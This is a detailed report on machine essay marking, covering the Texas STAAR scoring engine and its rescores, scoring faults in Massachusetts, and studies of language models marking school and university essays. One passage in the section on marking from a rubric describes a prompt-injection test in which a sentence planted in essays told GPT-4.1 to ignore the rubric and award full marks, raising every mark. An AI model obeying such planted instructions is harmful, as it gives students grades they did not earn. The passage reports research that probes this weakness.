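Texas tests children from third grade (aged eight or nine) to high school with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR. A redesign in 2023 added an essay at every grade, which gave the state six to seven times as many written answers to mark. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). In December 2023 the agency began using an automated scoring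 engine, with people as a backup. An official told The Texas Tribune (2024) that the agency would need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers that year, down from about 6,000. The agency later told The Austin Chronicle of a larger reduction, almost 10,000 scorers, and put the net savings at about $9.8 million.

The agency had told districts about the change in September 2023. It had also tried the engine on answers from spring 2023, which people had already marked, and found that it met the agency's criteria. But the agency didn't post the technical report on this trial until March 2024, after the engine had started marking real tests.

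The engine comes from the testing company Cambium Assessment. Like older feature-based engines, it measures properties such as spelling and sentence variety, but it also uses features related to meaning. The Texas Education Agency first trained it on about 3,000 answers that people had scored twice. The agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, explains that Cambium then retrained the engine on a sample of that spring's answers and rescored everything.

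Two people normally read each essay that goes to human scorers. Each reader gives it 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar, and their marks add up to a total out of 10. The engine imitates this with two models, one fitted to the first reader's marks and the other to the second's. Each model gives a probability for every possible mark, and the engine chooses the most likely total.

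For example, suppose the first model gives an essay a 20% chance of 0 for ideas, 50% of 1 and 30% of 2, and the second gives 10%, 40% and 50%. Multiplying the probabilities for each pair of marks gives a 33% chance of a total of 2, a 37% chance of 3 and a 15% chance of 4. The essay gets a 3, even though the engine's figures imply a 63% chance of a different total.

Essays then take one of several routes:

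1. **Automatic zero.** An essay with eight words or fewer gets no points, and neither does one with at least 80% of its text copied from the test. The same goes for blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know" and answers mostly in Spanish. Nobody reads these essays unless someone asks for a rescore.
2. **Random check.** About 10% of essays go to people at random.
3. **Unusual essays.** People read essays with unfamiliar vocabulary, and those for which the two models' marks are far apart.
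4. **Low confidence.** A separate calculation estimates how likely the engine's mark is to match a person's. Essays in roughly the lowest tenth go to people.

The human readers don't see the engine's score, and their score is final. In spring 2024, people scored about 29% of essays and another 10% got automatic zeros, which left about 61% scored by the engine alone. The Texas Education Agency uses only human scorers for the Spanish version of the test, according to its *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

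The low-confidence rule picks out the tenth of essays with the most doubtful scores, but it doesn't set a minimum level of confidence for the rest. If the engine did badly on a particular question, many essays with doubtful scores could fall outside that tenth.

On the random sample, the engine's total for ideas exactly matched the human total on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade, and its total for conventions matched on 54% to 61%. Two human readers gave the same mark only 60% to 74% of the time, while each of the engine's models matched a person 61% to 76% of the time. The engine's kappa was between 0.81 and 0.92. Across all grades, its average marks were within 0.04 standard deviations of the human averages for every group the agency checked, including Black, Latino and White students and those still learning English. Cambium had used about a sixth of these essays to build and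 test the engine, so the figures may slightly overstate how well it performs.

### The rise in zeros

In spring 2024, 39% of third-graders and 48% of fifth-graders in Texas got no points for their writing, according to the Dallas Observer's *Half of Dallas ISD Students Scored Zero on Writing STAAR*. Before the test's redesign, when only fourth- and seventh-graders had to write, about 5% got zero. Dallas schools superintendent Stephanie Elizalde said that the district's auditors had given fives and sixes to some of the essays that had received zeros.

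The agency blamed the new marking rules. Under the old rules, almost any attempt earned a point, but now an off-topic essay gets zero, however well written. An essay that gets zero for ideas also gets zero for conventions.

The agency's data supports this explanation. The table compares zeros for ideas in the random sample, which leaves out the automatic zeros.

| Test | Automatic zeros, % of all essays | Zeros from people, % of sample | Zeros from the engine, % of sample |
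|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 15.7 | 27 | 26 |
| Grade 4 | 11.3 | 24 | 18 |
| Grade 5 | 7.3 | 47 | 38 |
| Grade 6 | 8.3 | 33 | 27 |
| Grade 7 | 7.2 | 21 | 20 |
| Grade 8 | 8.7 | 22 | 19 |
| English I | 12.4 | 32 | 28 |
| English II | 9.1 | 23 | 21 |

People gave more zeros than the engine in every grade. If people had marked every essay that didn't get an automatic zero, about 38% of third-graders, 51% of fifth-graders, 27% of seventh-graders and 29% of eighth-graders would have got zero. The reported figures were 39%, 48%, 27% and 28%. The engine therefore probably didn't cause the rise, although individual children may still have received zeros they didn't deserve. The automatic zeros are harder to judge because nobody routinely checks them. A person would surely give most eight-word essays a zero, but might find something to credit in an essay that copies heavily.

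The teachers' union Texas AFT pointed out that about 80% of the written answers in the English II exam got zero in autumn 2023, compared with about a quarter that spring, when people had marked them all. The agency replied that many students who take the exam in autumn are retaking it after falling short. The table again supports the agency, since about 28% of essays would have got zero on the engine's marks in spring 2024, when the usual mix of students took English II and the engine did most of the marking.

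### What the rescores show

A district that doubts a mark can pay for a person to score the answer again. Dallas did this on a large scale, and The Dallas Morning News collected the results:

| Tests sent for rescoring | Number | Share with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | Over 4,600 | About 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas third grade, 2025 | About 450 | 85% |
| Alpine, a small West Texas district, 2025 | 79 | About 37% |
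| All of Texas, by late July 2025 | About 21,600 | 28% |

These percentages aren't error rates for the whole test. Dallas had to pay for each test whose score didn't improve, so it limited the number it sent and had good reason to choose those most likely to go up. The agency stresses that the improved scores are a small share of all tests (nearly 6,200 out of more than 3 million, or 0.2%). That comparison is just as misleading because, as with England's reviews of marking, it leaves out any wrong marks that nobody challenged.

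The agency also argued, in a letter to Alpine's superintendent, that requests had covered both human-scored and machine-scored answers, and that the changes came from the "inherent variability in evaluating writing". In the agency's 2024 figures, people and the engine gave different totals for ideas on an average of about 46% of randomly chosen essays. Neither was much more generous overall, so the person's mark was probably higher on about half of these, or 23% of all the essays. A rescore can't lower a mark. If the agency rescored essays at random, around a fifth might go up even if the engine had no bias. Districts choose promising cases, which should raise that share, so the statewide figure of 28% isn't evidence that the engine marks harshly, and Dallas's 35% is only weak evidence.

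In third grade, by contrast, scores rose by at least four points out of ten in nearly 40% of the Dallas cases. A gain that large requires a difference of at least two points on either ideas or conventions. In the 2024 random sample, only about 7% of third-grade essays differed that much on ideas, and a similar share did on conventions, so at most 15% could have differed by four points overall, in either direction.

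Something probably went wrong with the marking of third-grade essays in 2025. Clever selection might still explain the Dallas result, since the district has about 139,000 students, perhaps 10,000 of them in third grade, and even at the 2024 rates several hundred of those could have had essays that deserved much higher marks. But the district's success rate in all the other grades together works out at only about 30%, so its staff would have had to be far better at picking third-grade essays than any others. Across Texas, too, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. The human marks from that spring's random check would show whether the marking was at fault, because those essays weren't chosen for having marks that looked too low.

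A group of districts had already sued over the state's testing and school ratings, partly because of the scoring engine. They lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the human and machine scores matched, but not necessarily which was right. He also quoted Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and testified for the state. Ho blamed the low marks on a real decline in achievement.

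Brister is right about a single essay that moves by a point. But Cambium built the engine to predict human marks, and the agency uses the person's mark whenever it has both. A large and consistent gap between human marks and the engine's is therefore evidence against the engine by the agency's own standard. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the rescores were concerning but didn't prove that the engine was lowering scores. He was more worried that people would stop checking it over time.

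### Who gets a second reading

Parents have to request a rescore through their district, which pays $50 if the score doesn't improve, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. At that price, the unsuccessful requests from Dallas in 2025 would have cost about $176,000. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, doubted that parents at his school would risk $50, since most of its families have low incomes. He was grateful that the district took the risk for them. Texas has about 1,200 school districts and charter systems, but Dallas sent in a quarter of all the tests submitted for rescoring by late July. A child elsewhere with an equally doubtful score may have had no second reading because the district didn't request one.

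Jones's school submitted 59 tests for rescoring, and 22 received higher scores. Seven students went from failing to passing English, which allowed some to skip a remedial class and one to stay in a class period with the basketball team. These corrections arrive weeks after the school year ends, so students may spend much of the summer believing they have failed.

Texas also grades schools and districts from A to F, largely on their STAAR results, and five failing years in a row at one school can lead to a state takeover of its district. Some places also link teachers' pay rises to the scores. Even small errors in each child's mark can change a school's grade. After the 2025 ratings came out, the Arlington district sent tests back for rescoring. In December, 38 of its schools received higher scores, and some moved from an F to a D.

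ESC Region 13, a regional body that supports schools, explains in *STAAR and AI* that an improved score counts towards a school's rating only if the district requested the rescore before the deadline. If the request comes later, the improved score changes only the student's result. Arlington's ratings rose anyway, possibly because districts can also appeal against ratings.

Texas has since made some second readings automatic. Since December 2025, a person has rescored the essay of any student whose total test score is one point short of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic rescoring of some reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started early, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The students most likely to benefit from a small correction no longer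 depend on their district's budget. But the rule can miss students whose essays the engine has marked far too low. A third-grader who deserved four more points might be three points short of passing, and would still need the district to request a rescore.

The agency can also correct marks without waiting for a complaint. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit in September 2026 after experts reviewed answers of a word, number or short phrase. For instance, they might accept "ferst" for "first". The essay engine had not marked any of these answers. The review raised scores on 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, and the agency updated the affected schools' ratings without requiring an appeal.

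### The errors in Massachusetts

Massachusetts uses automated scoring for essays on its state tests, the MCAS. In grades 3 to 8, the engine gives the first score, and people also score 10% of the essays as a check. Every grade 10 essay gets one score from the engine and one from a person, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*.

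In July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' marks didn't fit their essays. The teacher told the principal and district leaders, and Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the assistant superintendent, read three of the essays. She thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six. The district alerted the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong marks, across 145 districts.

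The state said this came to an average of one or two students per district. That doesn't fit the other figures, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district, and each affected student would have needed to write at least five. The state blamed a temporary technical issue and said it gives districts preliminary results each year so that they can report problems. That process caught the fault, and reporting it didn't involve a fee like the one in Texas, but it worked because one teacher knew how the students usually wrote.

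In Massachusetts, the fault affected 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%. That rate doesn't show how often the engine's other marks would have matched a person's. In Texas, people and the engine often disagreed even when the engine was working as intended.

If the faulty essays were spread at random, the state's own checks should have turned up about 140 of them, because 10% of 750,000 essays is 75,000, and 0.19% of those is about 140. The number could have been 120 or 160 by chance, but the probability of missing all 1,400 is effectively zero. The true number in the sample could also have been higher, because people score all of the grade 10 essays.

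The checks may not have been what first revealed the problem because 140 errors hardly affect an average. If each affected essay was scored three points too low, the average mark in the sample would fall by less than 0.006 of a point and the rate of exact agreement by no more than 0.19 percentage points, and neither change would stand out. The sample would also have contained more than 20,000 ordinary disagreements if people and the engine disagreed about as often as individual readers and models did in Texas.

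A rule that flagged large gaps on single essays would have worked better, because a zero from the engine and a six from a person is hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion. Someone would then have had to look for the same fault in the other 90% of essays, since correcting only the sample would have left about 1,260 children with the wrong mark. The fault may also have affected a batch that missed the check, or arisen after the marking, when the scores were being recorded. Checkers might also have deferred to the engine's marks if they could see them.

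Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking only 10% of essays by hand might not be enough for such important tests. Checking more essays would have corrected more children's marks directly. But if the state didn't notice the problem from 140 faulty essays, it might not have noticed it from 280 either, unless it also changed what it looked for.

### New Jersey's 2026 plan

New Jersey planned to use Cambium's engine to score a new set of state tests in spring 2026, including the high-school graduation exam. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that the company won a two-year contract worth $58.7 million. Cambium was to train the engine on practice tests that students took in October and November 2025, after people had marked them. New Hampshire, which also uses Cambium, went back to human marking in 2024 because the engine wasn't ready for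 a batch of new essay questions, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported.

The plan drew objections, although it gave people a larger role than before. Cambium assumed people would score 25% of answers, whereas software alone had scored about 90% of essays the year before. New Jersey had been even more careful around 2016, when a person and a machine both marked every essay and a second person read it if the two marks were far apart. That arrangement would probably have caught the zero in Lowell.

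Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a nonprofit consulting firm, was comfortable with machines scoring about 80% of the writing, as long as people remained as a backup. Steve Beatty, the president of the state's largest teachers' union, wanted people to score all of it, or at least to check the writing of every student who failed a machine-scored section. Those checks would cost more than the automatic rescoring in Texas, but they would protect a student whose essay the engine had marked several points too low.

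## Large language models as essay markers

Texas trained its scoring engine on thousands of answers that people had marked, but a large language model (LLM) can mark an essay without such examples. A lecturer can paste a rubric and an essay into a chatbot and get a mark in seconds. How closely that mark matches a human one depends heavily on the model, the wording of the request and the essays.

### Marking from a rubric

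Karjus and colleagues tested several models on Estonian school-leaving essays, using a typical prompt (the text that a user gives a model). It contained the exam task, a description of what earns 0, 1, 2 or 3 points on one criterion, such as argument or punctuation, and then the essay. The model had to explain its reasoning before giving a mark. The researchers did this for each of nine criteria and added up the marks. Marking 781 ninth-grade essays this way with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

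A user can also put marked essays into the prompt as examples. A developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on marked essays. A fine-tuned model resembles the Texas engine, since both take their standard from human marks for the same kind of work. A model given only a rubric has to rely on patterns from its general training.

A language model is harder to inspect than the older feature-based engines, and it may give the same essay different marks on different runs. Its written explanation for a mark may not describe what produced the mark, and the company that runs the model can replace it with a version that marks differently.

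Language models also have a weakness that the older engines lacked. They receive the rubric and the essay as one piece of text, so a student can slip in instructions. Karjus and colleagues added a sentence to 100 essays telling the model to ignore the rubric and award full marks. GPT-4.1 raised every essay's mark, by an average of 6.4 points out of 27 and by 16 in one case. The prompt contained no defence against this trick, and a person reading the essay would probably notice the added sentence.

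### The Cambridge-led study

In May 2026 a team led by the University of Cambridge reported how three models had marked real undergraduate work, and the university summarised that report in *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with the full analysis. The two publications count as one study because they cover the same essays and models.

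The team collected 761 psychology essays that 125 student volunteers had submitted for assessment between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 133 came from supervised exams at Cambridge, 456 from coursework at Manchester Metropolitan, and 172 from a mixture of the two at Nottingham.

In March 2026 the team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash mark the essays out of 100. They used Gemini 3 Flash rather than Google's largest model because they needed one that could handle the whole collection reliably. The prompts contained no marked examples. The team used 153 essays to choose the best prompt for each model and tested the models on the other 608.

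British universities sort marks into degree classes: a First (70 or above), a 2:1 (60–69), a 2:2 (50–59), a Third (40–49) and a fail. The table shows how often the models put an essay in the same class as the human markers did. The last column shows how often giving every essay a 2:1 would have matched the human class.

| University | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Average of the three models' marks, weighted by accuracy | A 2:1 for every essay |
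|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 55% | 62% | 58% | 63% | 53% |
| Nottingham | 48% | 57% | 48% | 53% | about 50% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 37% | 34% | 35% | 35% | 36% |

The University of Cambridge described this as agreement about half the time, which is roughly the average of the three universities' figures for the combined models. But most of the essays came from Manchester Metropolitan, and across all 608 the figure was about 44%. The last column is more worrying. Giving everyone a 2:1 without reading a word would have worked almost as well at Nottingham, and slightly better than the combined models at Manchester Metropolitan. (The Nottingham figure in that column comes from the essays used to choose the prompts.)

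The models ranked the essays roughly by quality, which giving every essay a 2:1 would not do. The rank correlation between a model's marks and the human marks ranged from 0.58 to 0.67 at Cambridge and from 0.34 to 0.46 at the other two universities. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on a psychology degree in which two human markers' marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. The models were within that range at Cambridge and below it elsewhere. The highest kappa for a single model was 0.61, below the 0.70 that testing programmes commonly accept.

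The models' marks also depended more on style than the human marks did. The team measured 33 features of each essay, such as its length, range of vocabulary and readability. Together with the student's university, these accounted for 39% of the variation in the average of the three models' marks, but only 11% of the variation in the human marks. Averaging removes some random variation, which widens the gap, but the figure was at least 32% for each model alone. Complex sentences raised the models' marks but had no detectable effect on the human marks.

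The university's criticism that the models rewarded longer essays is weaker, because human markers also gave higher marks to long essays packed with information, by a similar amount.

The team also asked the models for feedback, and the models' comments were three to eight times as long as the original markers'. When the team kept the comments to a similar length, focus groups of staff and students found it hard to tell which ones people had written. The team saw some use for AI as a second check, but concluded that a person should always decide the final mark, as Ofqual already requires for England's school exams.

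### Compression towards the middle

All three models gave marks that were too close to the middle of the scale. This is called compression, and it can do serious harm without showing up in an average. Suppose a machine halves each essay's distance from an average of 62:

| Human mark | Class | Machine mark | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | First | 68 | 2:1 |
| 68 | 2:1 | 65 | 2:1 |
| 66 | 2:1 | 64 | 2:1 |
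| 64 | 2:1 | 63 | 2:1 |
| 62 | 2:1 | 62 | 2:1 |
| 38 | Fail | 50 | 2:2 |

The best student has lost a First and the student who had failed now passes, even though the average is still 62, the essays are in the same order, and the two sets of marks correlate perfectly.

On average, the combined models' marks were less than two marks too low for essays that people had marked between 60 and 64, but 11.6 too high for essays that people had marked below 50 and 11.9 too low for Firsts. When two essays' human marks differed by ten, their machine marks differed by about three on average.

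Some of that shrinkage would happen with a second human marker too. A mark of 75 is often a little generous, so a second person would on average give the essay less. If two people's marks are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.7, a ten-mark gap in the first person's marks becomes, on average, a seven-mark gap in the second's. The models shrank the gaps by much more than that. Their marks were also less spread out than the human marks in every comparison, with standard deviations 46% to 83% as large. But each essay had only one agreed human mark, so the study can't show exactly how much of the twelve-mark error on Firsts came from the models.

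The team may have made compression worse by picking the prompt with the smallest squared errors, a measure that gives the most weight to large mistakes. A marker who can't tell whether an essay deserves 55 or 75 does best on this measure by giving it 65.

Compression is hard to remove. Warning the three models that AI markers tend to bunch their marks, and telling them to use the full scale, improved none of them and made Claude slightly less accurate. Adding 3.9 to each of Claude's marks cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7 but left the marks just as bunched.

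Stretching the marks back out magnifies the model's mistakes on particular essays. The invented example has no such mistakes, so doubling each mark's distance from 62 would restore the human marks exactly. But if a real model gives 68 to an essay that deserves 65, the same stretch turns the 68 into 74, and an error of three marks becomes nine. When Corsi and colleagues stretched the real marks, kappa rose but so did the average error.

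### Model, prompt and university

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa at Cambridge but the lowest at the other two universities.

In May the researchers suspected that the models did worst at Manchester Metropolitan because its grades were the most spread out. In the October analysis, the combined models' average error was 8.3 marks there and 5.2 at Cambridge, but the mix of grades explained only 0.4 marks of the difference. Even on essays that human markers had scored between 60 and 69, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The students' writing, the assignments or the consistency of the human marking could be responsible, but the study couldn't separate their effects.

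Prompts mattered more for some models than for others. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts on each model, varying how much of the rubric they included, whether they gave the usual distribution of grades, and how they told the model to reach a mark. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks for Gemini, but only from 8.8 to 9.5 for GPT-5.4. Surprisingly, including the full rubric increased Gemini's error by 1.3 marks on average and made almost no difference to the other two models.

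A rubric can help with other tasks. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, two families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The middle-sized Llama, with 70 billion parameters (internal settings), performed best. On 24,728 American school essays with a single overall mark, the full rubric raised its kappa from 0.53 to 0.60. On 6,482 essays by English learners, with six separate marks for features such as grammar and cohesion, the full rubric lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24. This model also beat a Llama almost six times its size in every comparison, so choosing the largest model doesn't remove the need for testing.

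Averaging the marks of several models helped little in the Cambridge-led study because the models made the same mistakes. For 63% of essays, all three models marked higher than the human or all three marked lower, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. They agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. The human mark may have been wrong in some of these cases, but a university can't assume that three models are right because they agree.

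### Better results elsewhere

Other studies have found widely varying levels of agreement between language models and human raters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many of the values were below 0.70. Within one study, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and essays. The reviewers didn't calculate an overall average because the studies reported their results too differently, and some gave only their best figure.

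Most of these studies used OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old. The review is still a useful warning for universities because it found that agreement tended to be higher on well-known public collections of essays than on smaller sets of classroom work, which is what a university would be marking.

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, a German study with one of the most favourable results, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could replace one human marker without reducing agreement within the group. They tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 open-weight models, using 631 answers by economics and medical students, each marked by two to five people. With the best combination of model and prompt, the model could replace a human marker on 91 of the 103 marking criteria. A university would need its own human marks to find such a combination.

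Karjus and colleagues tested language models on Estonian trial exam essays from 2024, each of which had two human marks. The models did fairly well on the ninth-grade essays. The marks from OpenAI's o4-mini were neither too high nor too low on average, and its typical error was 2.7 points out of 27. The twelfth-grade essays, which demand more sustained argument, were harder to mark. GPT-4.1's marks were 1.7 points too high for the ninth-graders and 4.7 points too high for the twelfth-graders. Telling it not to be lenient reduced the twelfth-grade error by only 0.4 points. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on those essays, with marks 1.7 points too high.

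Many of the models' total marks fell outside the human range in the figures Karjus and colleagues report, although they conclude that the marks were always within it. For GPT-4.1 on the twelfth-grade essays, only 36% of the total marks fell within the range. The best result for any model was 68%, for o4-mini on the ninth-grade essays. The range was also wide, because it ran from the sum of the lower human marks on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones.

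Human marking in Estonia is imperfect. In 2024, 8.5% of the real twelfth-grade exam essays needed a third marker because the first two disagreed so much, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher mark.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays to the exam's criteria and then mark them. It gave 19 of them full marks, while none of the 764 twelfth-graders had received full marks from both human markers. Nobody else marked the model's essays, so there is no way to tell whether they were excellent or the model favours writing like its own.

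The strongest evidence for machine marking comes from a French language test that people take for purposes such as citizenship and immigration. For *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained engines based on CamemBERT, a French language model, on up to 27,683 marked essays. Unlike a chatbot, these engines don't follow a written rubric, so the study is more relevant to training on local marks than to prompting. One of the researchers works for the organisation that runs the test.

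The researchers tested the engines on 961 essays, each marked by between 9 and 55 people. The best engine gave exactly the right level, out of six, for 67% of the essays. Two of each essay's markers, picked at random, did so for 59% and 65%. The researchers found no bias by gender, task or the language candidates normally used.

The same engine had seemed less accurate, at 60%, on essays with only two human marks. The two sets of essays differed in other ways, but part of the apparent machine error was probably error in the human marks. The same may be true of the Cambridge-led study. Its models might have looked better against a panel's marks, though probably not by enough to make up for the compression.

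The French engine also made mistakes because it relied heavily on spelling. It placed some writers at the lowest level when human markers had put them two levels higher for their fluency and sentence structure. One candidate had typed "è" for "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A French reader would have understood the essay easily, but the engine marked it down severely. The organisation now uses an engine alongside human markers, who can catch problems such as off-topic answers.

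### Writers with different first languages

Like e-rater, language models can treat some groups of writers differently. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested this with Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model. The model was fine-tuned on 480 marked essays and then marked 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages.

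Gemma did well overall, putting 78% of essays in the right band (low, medium or high), with a kappa of 0.70. An earlier study that prompted GPT-3 to mark the same essays got a kappa of 0.39, although the two models differ in other ways besides Gemma's training on marked essays. Gemma's accuracy also held steady across eight essay questions it had never seen. Like the models in the Cambridge-led study, it tended to mark toward the middle, placing 42% of low essays too high and 27% of high essays too low.

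Within each band, however, the model marked speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This gap affected which band the model put writers in. Of the essays that human markers had rated high, the model agreed on 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Of the essays rated low, it raised 51% of the European group's to medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

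Gayed offers two explanations. The model may be reacting to features of the writing that are associated with a writer's first language but shouldn't affect the mark, or the European writers may have been better within each band. The second explanation is plausible, because 61% of the German speakers' essays were in the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'. A group with so many strong writers probably has more of them near the top of the band. The public collection gives only the bands, so deciding between the two explanations would require the original marks.

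The uneven mix of languages in the 480 training essays doesn't explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them, yet the model marked the Korean speakers relatively low and the Spanish speakers relatively high. It also marked Chinese speakers relatively low, whereas the older e-rater engine had scored essays from mainland China too high. We can therefore learn little about one program's fairness from a check on another.

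### Repeated runs and new versions

A language model can put the same essay in different degree classes when it marks it more than once, though students might reasonably expect the same result each time. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 of the essays five times, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 98% of the essays in the same class every time, and Gemini 3 Flash kept 99%. GPT-5.4 kept only 87%, so about one essay in eight changed class between runs. Averaging several runs would reduce this problem.

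Claude was highly consistent, but its marks for the Cambridge essays were 4.2 too low on average, and marking them again would have produced the same error.

A new version of a model could change every student's mark at once, and companies can update a model without announcing it. Gayed describes a 2024 study in which Pack and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Claude 2 and found that the correlation between machine and human marks fell between two dates.

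For this reason, Corsi and colleagues argue that a university needs evidence from its own assignments and must collect it again whenever the model changes. Academics who had approved marking by one version would have to approve the next before it marked anything. Corsi and colleagues also say that tests done elsewhere justify nothing locally. That is a little too strong, since those tests can show which models are worth testing locally. But their main argument is sound, because a new version is like a new examiner who marks every student's work, and no exam board would let a human examiner do that without first checking their marking.

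Approving the model again after every update would take staff time, which machine marking is supposed to save. A university could reduce the number of approvals by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where the model would change only when the university chose to change it. The university would still need to test the model when the assignments changed.

The check also has to include enough essays. Kucia and colleagues found that a very small sample was often enough to show that a model marked grammar too harshly, but that detecting bias in marks for content and organisation usually took many more essays. In the Cambridge-led study, the sample for choosing prompts included only 27 Cambridge essays and, by chance, none of the university's five Third-class essays. It therefore could not have shown how the models would mark the university's weakest students.

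## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Human review, which developers and officials often promise in answer to doubts about machine marking, may not fully correct the machine's mistakes if the reviewer sees its mark first. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. An anchored reviewer moves a wrong mark only part of the way towards the right one, or leaves it alone.

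### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how well 1,339 teachers in Greece corrected a plainly wrong mark. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, beside a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark. In the harsh condition, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient condition, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI system had. Every teacher then gave their own mark.

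The researchers measured how far the teacher's mark was from the fair one, regardless of whether it was too high or too low. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off in either condition.

| Condition | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

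In the harsh condition, the gap was 22% larger when the mark carried the AI label (0.30 on a base of 1.38), after adjusting for factors such as the teacher's subject, age and usual generosity. The raw averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. Either way, the label lowered the student's grade by a fraction of a mark. That would rarely matter on one exercise, but a machine that marks harshly pushes every student's grade down.

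In the lenient condition the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh condition. Goulas and colleagues report that an analysis of both conditions together found a significant difference between them. If the two estimates in the table are independent, however, they are only about 1.4 standard errors apart, so the difference between conditions is less certain than the effect in the harsh condition.

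The errors that teachers left uncorrected may be more worrying than the effect of the label. Teachers had the answers in front of them, yet their marks were still well over a point out on average, even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake. If nobody overshot the fair mark, they removed about half of the three-point error in the harsh condition and less than 40% in the lenient one. So they corrected generous errors less than harsh ones, whoever had supposedly made them.

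Anchoring could explain this, but the experiment had no group of teachers who marked without seeing a suggestion. Some teachers might have given the weak student more than a 2 anyway. Several said afterwards that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments that included an unassisted group. People sorted patterns of dark and light cells, some with help from an AI that consistently got one kind of pattern wrong. Those with help made more errors on that kind of pattern than those without, but almost none on the others, so the AI's advice had caused the mistakes. Sorting patterns is very different from marking, but the task was easy, which makes the errors harder to excuse.

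### Why teachers might believe a harsh machine

Megalokonomou explains the result in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." People don't give a lenient machine the same credit. The researchers asked teachers to rate the supposed marker's ability, fairness, intent and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. In the harsh condition, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares total more than 100% because the ratings overlap.

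The idea that strictness looks like competence is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. This explanation requires teachers to have thought the harsh AI more able than a harsh colleague. The paper is hard to follow here, because it says at one point that they did but elsewhere reports that they rated the AI as less able in both conditions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

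The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had little or no detectable effect on teachers who were older, had no postgraduate degree, taught science or felt less confident with technology. A school might well pick a teacher from the more affected groups to supervise its new marking software. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences.

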